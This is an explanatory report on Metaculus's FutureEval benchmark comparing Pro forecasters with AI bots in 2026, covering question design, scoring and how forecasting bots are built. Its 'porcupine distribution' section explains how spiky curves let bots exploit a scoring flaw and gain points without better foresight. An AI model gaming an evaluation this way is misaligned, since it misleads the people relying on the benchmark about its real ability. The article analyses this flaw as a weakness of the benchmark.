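# FutureEval Summer 2026: how professional forecasters and AI bots compared

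## What FutureEval is and what it reported for summer 2026

FutureEval is a benchmark that Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses to measure how well AI systems predict real events. In its summer 2026 season, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

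Ben Wilson published the figures for Metaculus on 1 December 2026 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. On Metaculus's scale, 0.26 points is roughly the difference between giving the eventual outcome a 50.1% chance and giving it 50%. Humans had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the closeness of the summer contest matters more than who came first. Wilson concludes only that the sample does not provide enough evidence to confirm a real human lead.

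### Questions, probabilities and resolution

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. It publishes questions about future events, and its users answer with probabilities. According to Metaculus' FutureEval home page, *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the platform had gathered more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions in 12 years. The questions cover subjects such as elections, wars, car deliveries, epidemics and spaceflight.

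A forecast on a yes/no question is a single probability. In June 2026, for example, Metaculus showed a 5% chance that one of the football World Cup's hosts (the United States, Mexico and Canada) would reach the semifinals. About one in twenty of the events to which a good forecaster gives 5% should happen, so nobody can check such a forecast against a single result.

Other questions need more than one number. For Iceland's August 2026 referendum on the European Union, users spread their probability over four ranges for the Yes vote. They gave a 67.1% chance that Yes would get half the vote or less and lose, a 21.2% chance that it would get between 50% and 53%, and the remaining probability to higher shares. For a quantity such as a price, the forecaster submits a probability distribution, in effect a curve showing how likely each value is.

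FutureEval's tournaments use all of these forms. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the report on the season before summer, gives an example of each:

| Type | What forecasters had to predict | What they submitted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (yes/no) | Whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026 | One probability | Yes |
| Numeric | The average US price of a gallon of regular gasoline in April 2026 | A probability distribution over prices | $4.103 |
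| Multiple choice | Where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record: first, second or third, fourth to tenth, or lower | A probability for each option | Second or third |

Metaculus resolves a question, meaning it settles the answer, once the outcome is public. The question's text states in advance what will count and often names the source that will be used. For gasoline, that source was the US Energy Information Administration, and for the temperature ranking it was NOAA, the US weather and climate agency. Because question writers cannot foresee everything, Metaculus sometimes finds that it cannot resolve a question fairly. It then annuls the question, and nobody is scored on it. In the spring season, it annulled 30 of 327 questions.

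### Pros and bots

Metaculus selects Pro forecasters, or Pros, for their excellent forecasting records on the platform and their history of explaining their reasoning clearly. They are therefore a much harder standard than the general public, or even the typical Metaculus user. The human team had ten Pros.

A bot is a program, built around one or more AI language models, that researches a question and submits a forecast without human help. Its maker can usually keep improving the code during the season. The makers include startups, non-profits, independent researchers and students. By Metaculus's count, hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring. The number of bots grew from 173 in spring to 274 in summer.

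Some of those bots belong to Metaculus. These Metac Bots all use a standard prompt, so differences in their scores mostly reflect the language model rather than the programmer's skill. A name such as "metac-gpt-4o+asknews" identifies the model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) and the news search service (AskNews). The Metac Bots compete in the tournament but cannot win money.

The FutureEval home page shows some of the questions on which Pros and bots disagreed most. One was whether China's youth unemployment rate would exceed 18% for August 2024. The Pros gave this a 6% chance because they expected the usual seasonal fall after a spike in July. The bots gave it 62%, and the rate did exceed 18%. The Pros put the chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl at 78% and the bots put it at 20%, and he did not attend.

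Another question was whether any Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest on the site in early 2025. The Pros looked up the standings, found two of the bots at 277th and 299th, and put the chance at 0.7%. The bots failed to find their own current rank and forecast 81%, relying on general optimism about AI progress. One of them did reach the top 100. The bots scored far better on this question despite knowing less about it, which is a good reason to trust averages over many questions more than any single result. Metaculus picked these examples because they were extreme, so they are weak evidence of how the two sides usually compare.

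### The parts of FutureEval

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), an overview for newcomers, divides the project into a model leaderboard, bot tournaments and human baselines. The summer result comes from comparing the bot tournament with one of the human baselines.

The main bot tournament runs three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes each season. For summer, Metaculus planned 300 to 500 questions, some written for the tournament and others taken from its public site. The first opened on 18 May 2026, and Metaculus planned to stop adding new ones a few weeks before 1 September. Bot makers could enter at any point, starting with zero points in the middle of the table, and could submit a rough version and improve it later. To be eligible for prize money, they also had to fill in a survey about how their bot worked, and much of what Metaculus knows about the methods of successful bots comes from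 those surveys.

MiniBench is a smaller, two-week contest with $1,000 in prizes and about 60 questions, which software writes and resolves. Metaculus expects this automation to make the results somewhat noisier. MiniBench is mainly useful for testing changes to a bot, because makers can learn in about two weeks whether a change helped, instead of waiting months for results from the main tournament. Metaculus advertises roughly $175,000 in prizes per year, made up of three main tournament seasons at $50,000 each and about 26 MiniBenches at $1,000 each.

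For the model leaderboard, Metaculus runs all the major AI models itself, without outside bot makers. It gives them one simple, fixed prompt on most of the open questions on its site and updates the ranking as those questions resolve. It sets GPT-4o's score at zero and measures the other models against it. It counts only the forecasts from a model's first year on the platform, because accuracy tends to fall as a model's training data goes out of date. The leaderboard is therefore the better guide to how fast the underlying models are improving. The tournament comes closer to showing the best forecasts anyone can currently get from them, since entrants may use any model, any search tool and as much custom code as they like.

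Metaculus has two human baselines. One is its ordinary user community, which forecasts the tournament questions that also appear on the public site. The other, more demanding baseline is the Pros. Metaculus recruits them each season to forecast around 100 of the tournament's questions and compares them with the bots on those questions.

Running a bot costs money because each question requires a series of searches and calls to language models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate credits that cover some of this for participants, and AskNews provides free searches under a partnership. The three donors of credits are therefore helping to pay for a test of their own models. The donations don't affect how a question resolves or how Metaculus scores it, but they could plausibly affect which models people build on. When Metaculus announced the summer season, it noted that OpenAI credits had run out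 faster than the others and that it would probably ask bot makers to use fewer of them.

FutureEval began in the third quarter of 2024 as a set of quarterly tournaments called AI Benchmarking, and Metaculus published the first comparison of bots and humans on 9 October of that year. After mid-2025 the seasons grew to about four months. The series became FutureEval on 12 February 2026, five weeks into the spring season, so write-ups from 2024 and 2025 mostly use the earlier name. Summer 2026 was the sixth season in which a bot team competed against a Pro team.

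### Why use forecasting to test AI

Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Once those problems and answers are in a language model's training text, much of which comes from the internet, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Forecasting questions avoid this problem because their answers do not exist yet. For example, when a bot submits its probability for next month's gasoline price, the model cannot have been trained on that price. Metaculus calls the method "guaranteed leak-proof" for this reason.

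Backtesting is a faster way to test forecasting, in which researchers ask a model what it would have predicted on questions that have already been resolved. It gives results in an afternoon and can cover thousands of questions, but the answers can leak to the model in several ways. The model may have seen the outcome in its training data, particularly if its developer is vague about the cutoff date. A search tool may also return a misdated article written after the event.

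Telling the model to ignore information it already has does not work well either. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of its own analyses and about 80 outside works, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in a standard measure of forecast error when language models had to forecast as if the outcome were unknown. Metaculus accepts backtesting as a tool for developing bots but calls for live tests, rather than backtests, to prove that a bot has matched the best human forecasters.

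Metaculus has other arguments for using forecasting as a test. Models have reached nearly perfect scores on some reasoning benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks useless for distinguishing good models from better ones. No one can predict the future perfectly, and question writers can always make the task harder by asking about more obscure or more distant events. Forecasting is also useful in practice. A government or company that asks an AI system whether a risk is small enough to ignore needs to know how reliable the system is when it calls something unlikely, and a record of its past probabilities and the actual outcomes is about the most direct evidence available.

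Live testing is slow, however. The last spring questions opened in mid-April 2026, but Metaculus published its report on them on 2 September, and the summer results came out in December. Language models change a lot in that time, so each report describes bots that their makers may already have replaced.

Each season also needs new questions. A model released in the autumn cannot be tested on the summer ones, because by then many of the answers are on the web. Quiet months are easier to predict than turbulent ones, so if the bots' raw accuracy rises from one season to the next, the bots may be better or the season may just have been easier. Metaculus deals with this by having Pros forecast the same questions in the same weeks, since an easy season is easy for both teams.

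## How the questions are set and answered

Many FutureEval questions start out on Metaculus's public site. When Metaculus announced the spring 2026 season, it planned to import most of the questions from its regular feed. Using these questions let it compare the bots with the Community Prediction, a median of ordinary users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. For summer, it planned no new question types "or other similar changes". The spring procedures are therefore a good guide to summer's, and the detailed figures below are from spring.

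The 327 spring questions fell into 17 categories, including law, space, nuclear risk, cryptocurrencies and Metaculus itself. One question was whether OpenAI would file the first paperwork for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026, and another was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. Yes/no questions made up 56%, numeric questions 31% and multiple-choice questions 13%, roughly the same mix as on the public site.

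Of the yes/no questions, 67% resolved No, close to the usual 70% on Metaculus. Many such questions are about whether something will change by a deadline, and most things don't change that quickly. A forecaster who knew only this rate would score better by always giving Yes a 33% chance than by always giving it 50%.

### How Metaculus chooses the shared questions

Each week in spring, Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from those it was about to give the bots, with some constraints to spread out the work. The Pros got 100 questions over 14 weeks, or about seven a week, while the bots got about 23 a week.

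Random selection matters because staff who picked the questions by hand could easily favour one side without meaning to. Questions that depend on judging a politician's motives might suit the Pros, for instance, while those that require looking up a long series of statistics might suit the bots.

Metaculus could score 99 of the 100 shared questions: 63 yes/no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice. Yes/no questions made up a somewhat larger proportion of the shared set than of the whole tournament. Nine multiple-choice questions are too few to show much about that format, since one surprising outcome can change the average a lot.

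### When each side answers

In spring, Metaculus released one question to the bots every two hours, day and night, and kept each open for 90 minutes. The bots collected the questions and submitted their forecasts through Metaculus's programming interface.

The Pros had three days to forecast each shared question, while the bots first received it 90 minutes before it closed. For both sides, only the forecast in place at closing time counted towards the score.

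The windows were longer in the first season, in the third quarter of 2024. Metaculus opened five to ten yes/no questions at 10:30 each morning, New York time, and left them open for 24 hours. It banned people from submitting forecasts by hand, but bot makers could still start their programs manually once a day. Now that 90-minute windows open around the clock, a bot has to run unattended. The short windows also make it harder for a maker to slip in human judgement, since someone would have to be awake at all hours.

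The ban on human help still applied in spring 2026. The rules on that season's web page, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, required every bot to explain its reasoning in a comment with each forecast. Makers had to be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot worked, and to let Metaculus inspect the code. Each user could enter only one bot for prizes, which kept people from entering dozens of variants and collecting money for the luckiest.

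### What each side can see

Metaculus kept the Pros' tournament private for the whole spring season so that bots couldn't copy their forecasts. It also hid the bots' forecasts so that the Pros couldn't consult them in the last 90 minutes. But the Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in its comment section.

Bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts, but those with a search tool can still find other human opinion, such as polls, analysts' estimates and betting odds. If a question also appears on the public site, a bot may find the Community Prediction there, although Metaculus often hides it for a while after the question opens. In 2024, Metaculus hid it for the full 24 hours in which bots could answer.

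Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a critique of a different benchmark, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, similarly complains that nobody has explored whether the leading AI systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. Good Judgment is a company that provides forecasts by its own panel of top forecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

In FutureEval the Pros can look up the same polls and prices as the bots, so comparing the two teams is still reasonable. But the bots may score well partly because they are good at finding and combining human forecasts, and they might do worse on a subject that no human had yet forecast.

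### Resolution and annulment

Most spring questions were due to resolve by 8 May 2026, and Metaculus allowed until 31 May for slow sources. Its competition rules give it sole discretion over the final resolution. Metaculus also runs bots in the tournament and lists Pro forecasters among its services, so it has some stake in both sides. This hardly matters for a question about the price of gasoline, because anyone can check the government's figure, but it matters more when the answer depends on how someone reads the question's wording.

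Metaculus annulled 30 questions in spring. Of these, 29 were bot-only, and one was a shared question that turned out to be too ambiguous to resolve. If faulty questions had been equally common in both groups, Metaculus would have annulled about nine of the 100 shared questions, and the difference is too large to put down to luck.

Metaculus does not explain why. Perhaps staff checked the Pros' questions more carefully, or ten people discussing a question for three days caught problems early enough to fix them. The shared questions seem to have had fewer problems than the rest. This does not directly favour either team, since both answered the same questions, but it means the contest includes few of the badly worded questions that an AI system will often get in everyday use.

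### Whom the unequal conditions favour

Three days is a big advantage for the Pros, who can read the background, leave a question overnight and come back to it. The bots' short window is probably less of a handicap than it looks, because a program can run many searches at once. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won in spring, runs several research processes in parallel before it forecasts. However, the window is too short for a bot maker to spend a whole day of computing on one question.

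The timing also gives the bots fresher information. In the example above, news that broke on Wednesday night would be available to every bot on Thursday morning. A Pro who answered on Monday would have to come back and revise the forecast to use that news, and some questions close in the middle of the night. Three days of news could decide a question about an event due within the week, but will usually change little for an event two months away.

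Discussion probably helps the Pros. If one of them finds an obscure data release or notices a catch in the resolution criteria, the other nine can use it. But people who read each other's forecasts tend to drift towards the same answer, and a pooled forecast works best when the forecasters make different mistakes. Discussion also affects comparisons between individual Pros and bots, because each Pro could consult nine colleagues, whereas each bot worked without seeing the others' forecasts.

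Bot makers can improve their programs during the season, for example by switching to a newer language model. This favours the bots, especially when AI companies release new models every few months. The tournament therefore measures what a team of people and software can achieve over four months of maintenance, and a bot left unchanged after January might have done worse. Metaculus did not change its own Metac Bots during the season.

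Some bots left more questions unanswered than the Pros did. Seven of the ten Pros answered all 99 shared questions in spring, and the other three missed one to three each. Preseen-Chestnut, a member of the bot team, answered only 71. Service outages and badly formatted answers caused some of the bots' missed questions. When a bot missed a question, Metaculus pooled the forecasts of the remaining team members, so the team probably lost little.

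It is hard to say which side gains more from these conditions overall. Every shared question had the same conditions, so the results can't show how many points each one is worth. The summer gap was only 0.26 points, so almost any of the conditions could have determined which team finished ahead.

### Rejected forecasts on numeric questions

On a numeric question, Metaculus sets a lower and an upper bound and expects forecasters to put most of their probability between them. Its system rejects any forecast that puts none, or almost none, inside the bounds, because the score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. That logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so one absurd forecast could outweigh a whole season of good ones.

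If the bounds for the price of a gallon of gasoline are $3 and $6, and a bot confuses cents with dollars and predicts about $410, the system rejects the forecast. Unless the bot submits a valid forecast before the window closes, it gets no score on that question, which is much better than the score its mistaken forecast would have received. Metaculus occasionally saw this with its own bots, mostly those built on weaker models, and expects that other bot makers had the same problem.

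The website also stops people from entering forecasts that bad, so Metaculus considers the two sides to be treated equally in this respect. But people rarely make such mistakes, so the rule mainly helps the bots. The effect on the bot team is probably small, because a bot that often failed in this way would struggle to reach the top ten. Such mistakes are a bigger problem for anyone who uses a bot's forecasts directly, because without a similar check they would receive the $410 prediction and might act on it.

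### Porcupine distributions

Some quantities can only be whole numbers. One spring question was how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a particular month, with a range of 0 to 150. Metaculus sometimes launched such questions in its continuous format, which treats 60.5 aircraft as a possible outcome.

In that format, a forecaster draws a curve over the range, and the score depends on how high the curve is at the actual outcome. Two forecasters might both think there is a 5% chance that Airbus delivers exactly 60 aircraft. One draws a smooth curve, which spreads that 5% evenly from 59.5 to 60.5. The other squeezes the same 5% into a spike around 60, a quarter as wide and so four times as high, and does the same at every other whole number. If Airbus delivers 60 aircraft, the second forecaster scores much better, although both had the same opinion about Airbus.

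Metaculus calls the spiky curve a "porcupine distribution". The spikes accurately describe the possible outcomes, since aircraft deliveries come in whole numbers. A bot can generate the curve with a few lines of code, but a person would have to build it by hand on the website, spike by spike. This flaw in the question format gives bots an advantage unrelated to foresight.

When Metaculus finds the problem, it converts the question to a discrete one, in which each possible outcome has its own probability. The Airbus question then had 152 outcomes, one for each number from 0 to 150 and one for anything higher. In this format, the two forecasters in the example would get the same score. Metaculus designed the discrete format for questions with at most 200 outcomes.

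The fix depends on someone noticing that a question needs it, and the trick could also work on statistics that agencies publish in coarse steps, such as an unemployment rate rounded to one decimal place. GreeneiBot2, a leading bot, builds its numeric forecasts from "percentiles and spikes", according to its public description. It could therefore produce such curves routinely, so any question that Metaculus failed to convert would have given the bots an advantage. Spikes are also a sensible choice on discrete questions, so the description doesn't show that the bot gained anything unfairly.

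### What the questions leave out

All the spring questions were due to resolve between January and May 2026, so even the longest forecasts were made less than five months ahead. Longer forecasts would be hard to include in a tournament that awards prizes every season.

Up-to-date information helps more with short-term questions than with long-term ones. March's gasoline price is a strong clue to April's, so a program that finds the latest figure has most of what it needs for a good forecast. March's price is a much weaker clue to the price in 2035, for which a forecaster has to consider electric cars, oil discoveries and future wars. Bots that match the Pros over a few months might do better or worse than them over ten years, and FutureEval provides almost no evidence either way.

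The main tournament doesn't require anyone to update a forecast after the question closes. A government worried about a war wants a new estimate whenever the situation changes. Bots might be good at such updates, since a program can repeat its research every hour at little cost, or they might overreact to each headline. Metaculus runs a separate $7,500 contest, Market Pulse, in which bots have to keep revising numeric forecasts while the questions are open.

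The subject matter is also limited. Good Judgment objects that some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a climate database. It says its own clients ask about new geopolitical situations and poorly documented risks. FutureEval included an almost identical question about the temperature ranking of March 2026, so the objection applies to part of this tournament too, though less to the questions on law and geopolitics.

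None of FutureEval's formats covers conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Somebody choosing between two policies needs these forecasts, but they are hard to score because only one policy will be tried. Alexander thinks that AI already equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers now need to find out how quickly its performance declines on other kinds.

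## How a forecasting bot arrives at a probability

The simplest bots in FutureEval are Metaculus's own Metac Bots. For each question, a Metac Bot searches once for news, passes the results to a language model with a prompt of about 30 lines, and asks it for a forecast five times. The bot then combines the five answers into one and submits it. Most other bots extend this routine with more searching, more models or some arithmetic at the end. Metaculus also gives newcomers a template that works similarly, which they can change as much as they like.

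### The standard prompt

Metaculus published its prompt for yes/no questions with the spring results. In it, Metaculus tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job and that the tournament question is the interview question. The bot's code fills in the background, the resolution criteria and their fine print, a long summary of recent news, and the current date.

The prompt also states that the resolution criteria have not yet been satisfied, because bots often mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain forecast. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 builders whose bots had recently won prizes in the tournament, and heard of several such cases. One bot forecast with near certainty that Google's share price would rise above a certain level, because it had found that the price had been above that level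 before. Another builder's model had the wrong current date, so it treated a coming "May 25" as a day in an earlier year.

Before it gives a probability, the model has to write down four things:

- how much time is left until the outcome is known
- what the outcome will be if nothing changes
- a scenario that leads to No
- a scenario that leads to Yes

For example, one spring question was whether OpenAI would file the first paperwork for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. If nothing changed, the answer would be No. In a No scenario, the company might still be preparing its accounts at the deadline, while in a Yes scenario it might hurry to list before a rival. The model then has to weigh these possibilities against the number of weeks left.

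Metaculus tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is sensible because about two-thirds of the yes/no questions resolve No. It may also counteract a bias in the research, since journalists write more about what could happen than about what will probably stay the same.

The last line of the answer has to be a percentage so that the code can find it. The model writes this number the same way it writes the sentences before it, rather than calculating it, so the answer can differ from one run to the next.

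### Numeric questions

On a numeric question, the bot has to produce a probability curve over the possible values. It usually asks the model for percentiles, such as the gasoline prices that the true figure has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. The code then draws a curve through these points.

This step is easy to get wrong. According to Metaculus, several prize winners in the Fall 2025 season complained that the template handled numeric questions poorly. One of them did better after asking the model for an average and a standard deviation instead of percentiles. Nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring, uses a smoothing method called PCHIP, which joins the points without adding bumps or dips that aren't in the model's forecast. Its maker borrowed the method from Panshul42's open-source bot, which Metaculus named the winner of the second quarter of 2025.

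A builder who had once forecast professionally used a much more elaborate approach. In each of six runs, the model described a low, a middle and a high outcome, then split each of those into three again. The code drew its curve through the resulting 54 predictions. Dhawka and colleagues note that this bot was one of the less competitive in their sample.

### Choosing a language model

In spring, Metaculus ranked its 65 Metac Bots against one another. A score of zero is the group's average. The table shows seven of the bots, all of which used AskNews for research.

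| Language model | Reasoning setting | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | High | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | High | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | High | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Standard | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Standard | 6.5 | 3.7 to 9.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Standard | 6.2 | 2.9 to 9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | Standard | 4.6 | 1.3 to 7.8 |

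The first four models are too close to rank. It is still surprising that a model as old as o3 is among them (it was already Metaculus's best model in the second quarter of 2025) and that GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5.1. Metaculus suggests that the standard prompt may suit some models better than others. Some bot makers have also concluded that newer models are not always better forecasters.

The reasoning setting controls how much intermediate text a model produces before it answers. Metaculus tested eight models at both a standard and a higher setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, all eight would favor the higher setting by chance once in 256 attempts (one-sided p = 0.004). However, the eight comparisons are not fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. A few questions that happened to reward longer reasoning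 could have raised the higher setting's scores in several comparisons at once. The benefit also varied a lot between models, and was 6.8 points for GPT-5.1 but only 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

Rewording the prompt seems to matter less. Metaculus used software to search for a better prompt for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, by rewarding forecasts that were close to the Community Prediction. The new prompt beat the original on that measure but did worse in the live tournament of autumn 2025, averaging 2.8 points per question against 4.7. The evidence on optimised prompts is mixed, though, because a GPT-4.1 bot with one came seventh of the 65 in spring. Prompts that told the model to reason in a "Bayesian" way, updating a starting probability step by step, did badly in two separate experiments.

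For the first four seasons, the choice of model mattered more than anything else about a bot. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 makers who answered Metaculus's survey used a frontier model, one of the strongest available. Metaculus concluded that the scaffold, the code around the model, makes a much larger difference once everyone has a good model. The five best bots with scaffolds that season beat a plain bot running the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points per question. Since frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold helps as much as about nine months of model improvement.

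That estimate is rough. The ends of the range correspond to about six and twelve months, and Metaculus chose the five bots after seeing the results, so some of their lead was probably luck. But the standard bot has fallen in rank since then, which also suggests that scaffolds have become more valuable.

### Searching for evidence

A language model's training data ends at a fixed date, so a bot needs a way to find out what has happened since. Bot makers can choose from several commercial search services, and the choice seems to matter little. In spring, eleven Metac Bots used the same older model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research set-ups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with an average of 3.5 points and AskNews scored 3.2, but the confidence interval for Sonar Pro ran from −2.0 to 9.0. Metaculus has compared services over three seasons, and a different one tends to win each time.

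One of those bots did no research. AskNews beat it, but their confidence intervals overlapped, so this experiment alone does not clearly show that searching helps. Overlapping intervals are a crude test when bots answer the same questions, and noise could easily hide a real benefit. A single batch of news may also be of limited use to a model that cannot follow up on what it reads.

An experiment on the AIA Forecaster supports this last explanation. The AIA Forecaster is a forecasting system from AIA Labs, a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested what each part of the system contributes. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does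 not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

The questions came from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, and their forecasting period had already passed, so this was a backtest. In the simpler kind of search, the model wrote three queries and received the results in one batch. In agentic search, it chose a query, read the results and then chose the next query. Alur and colleagues tried both kinds with two search services, which they did not name.

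| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.123 |
| Service B, one batch | 0.122 |
| Service B, agentic | 0.118 |
| Service A, one batch | 0.117 |
| Service A, agentic | 0.114 |

With the weaker service, a single batch of search results was hardly better than none. Agentic search helped with both services. Search may help much more when questions depend on recent news. According to Metaculus's review of the field, removing search in a live test of the same system made its Brier score 3.6 times as high.

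GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, uses news searches and longer research reports from AskNews, two Perplexity services and a search through GPT-5, according to its maker's public description. It also opens the web pages that the question names as its source, takes screenshots and has a model read them. Metaculus repeats this description but does not credit any part of it for the bot's success. Other bots may have used similar methods and done worse.

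In one example from the interviews, one of the best bots had to forecast how many "Freedom Cities" a website would list. It took an image of the page and counted 29 dots. It then noticed that the page dated from 2022, looked up the author on LinkedIn, and found that the author had changed jobs at about the time the updates stopped. The bot concluded that nobody was likely to add another city and gave 29 a 90% probability. The builder said the question went very well and now includes the case in the bot's prompt as an example of curiosity.

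Bots often have trouble getting the data they need. Useful figures may appear in an interactive dashboard only after someone clicks several filters, and search engines do not index them. One bot builder wanted the current price of plywood and thought the hardware chain Home Depot would be a good source, but the company makes automated access difficult. The same builder has worked out how to read several data services and copies their figures into a private database for the bot.

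A bot can take a shortcut by looking up other people's forecasts. Several builders had their bots start from the Community Prediction and adjust it for the latest news. Metaculus has since switched off bots' access to it, partly to test them in the more realistic situation where no consensus is available. Some bots instead use prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet implies a probability. The market's question seldom exactly matches the tournament's, so the bot has to allow for differences in wording and deadlines.

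Alur and colleagues measured how much knowing the market price helps a model on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets. A model without search scored 0.116, and telling it the price improved this to 0.103 (lower is better). But the price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it. With agentic search, the system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it. A model seems to need good evidence of its own before its adjustments improve on the market price.

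### Combining repeated forecasts

Two runs of the same bot on the same question can give quite different answers. One may find an important article that the other misses, or start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past). Taking the mean or median of several runs reduces this random variation.

The standard Metac Bot repeats only the forecast. All five of its runs read the same news summary, so they will all miss anything the search missed. The AIA Forecaster also repeats the research, using several agents that each search and forecast without seeing the others' work.

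Nostreambot, which came 11th in spring, gets forecasts from several companies' models and takes the median. Its maker, Jan Flatley-Feldman, includes Grok because its errors tend to differ from those of the other models. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, has designed a similar combination of four models for the same reason but has not used that version live.

Alur and colleagues found that having another model read all the forecasts and decide between them was clearly less accurate than taking a simple average, because the model gave too much weight to unusual opinions. They then had a supervising model look for points on which the agents disagreed and run extra searches to settle them before producing a forecast. These searches typically check a base rate or a factual claim. This method worked better, and they credit the improvement to the new evidence.

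Elaborate weighting schemes have a poor record. One builder in the interview study asked for a confidence score with each of eight predictions and used the scores as weights in the average. The models gave nearly every prediction a score between 50 and 80, so the weights were almost equal. The builder subtracted a constant from every score to increase the relative differences, but the bot was still among the weaker ones in the sample. Another builder tried several models and a reviewing bot, used two or three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), and saw little improvement.

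A builder whose bot finished in the top five told Dhawka and colleagues that "complexity is unintuitively bad". Another builder reached the top 15 with one model and no averaging. But 86% of the prize winners in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts, and some builders who cut runs to save money said they regretted it. Running a bot a few times is probably worth the money, but running it 54 times probably isn't.

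### Recalibration and caps

Some bots adjust the combined forecast because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues describe cases in which the evidence justified about 85% and the model gave 60%. Even when an outcome was certain, models often gave 95%, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. They suspect that this comes from training on people's ratings of the models' answers, and found that changing the prompt did little to stop it.

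Their remedy is Platt scaling, or logistic recalibration. It works on the odds of an event, which are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen. The formula is:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original forecast, p′ is the corrected one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bot maker estimates a and b from earlier forecasts on questions that have since resolved. The correction pushes forecasts away from 50% if a is greater than 1 and pulls them towards 50% if a is less than 1. The value of b shifts all the forecasts towards Yes or No.

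Suppose a is 1.5 and b is 0. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. Raising 4 to the power of 1.5 gives 8, so the new odds are 8 to 1, or about 89%. The same calculation changes 60% to 65% and 20% to 11%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

If events that the bot puts at 80% actually happen 89% of the time, the correction improves its average Brier score on them by about 0.008. If they happen 80% of the time, the bot was already well calibrated, and the correction worsens the score by the same amount. So a maker has to check the bot's record before applying the correction, and a setting that suited last year's model may be wrong for this year's.

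Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, both statistically significant. An improvement of 0.016 is equivalent to correcting an error of about 13 percentage points on every question. Metaculus also cites a test on 177 already resolved questions, in which the correction lowered a model's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The human crowd scored 0.0952, so the model beat it only after the correction, which the researchers had not applied to the crowd.

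Bot makers disagree about whether such adjustments help. In the spring 2026 survey, bots that used code to push their forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to score lower than the rest, but that could easily be chance. Some makers may guess the size of the push instead of estimating it from past forecasts. Newer models may also hedge less than the ones Metaculus tested in early 2025.

Other makers keep their bots' forecasts within a range, such as 3% to 97%. This reduces the loss when a misreading makes a bot wrongly certain. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, raising a forecast from 97% to 99% gains about 2 points if the event happens and loses about 110 if it does not. The higher forecast improves the average score only if the bot is right more than 98% of the time in such cases, and a bot that sometimes misreads dates may well not be right that often.

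### The AIA Forecaster's results

The full AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 on 498 ForecastBench questions, while OpenAI's o3 scored 0.1221 without the scaffold. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, top forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock first identified, scored 0.1110. The difference between the system's score and the superforecasters' is not statistically significant, and Alur and colleagues describe the result as the first verified case of expert-level forecasting at scale.

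Relying on a backtest weakens that claim, because search results can reveal the answers. Alur and colleagues used another model to look for such leaks, checked 502 of its decisions by hand, and estimated that about 1.65% of the search results contained a leak. The rate is low, but each forecast draws on many results. Metaculus considers this the most careful of the studies claiming that AI has matched superforecasters, but does not consider it conclusive.

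The system also did worse on harder questions. Alur and colleagues took 322 questions on politics, economics and technology from a busy prediction market and asked each at five dates. The market scored 0.1106 and the AIA Forecaster 0.1258. An average of the two beat the market alone, so the system had found some information that traders missed or underrated. In a live test on 64 market questions in August 2025, the system scored 0.1002, but the sample was too small to tell whether it did better or worse than the market.

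### What bot makers report

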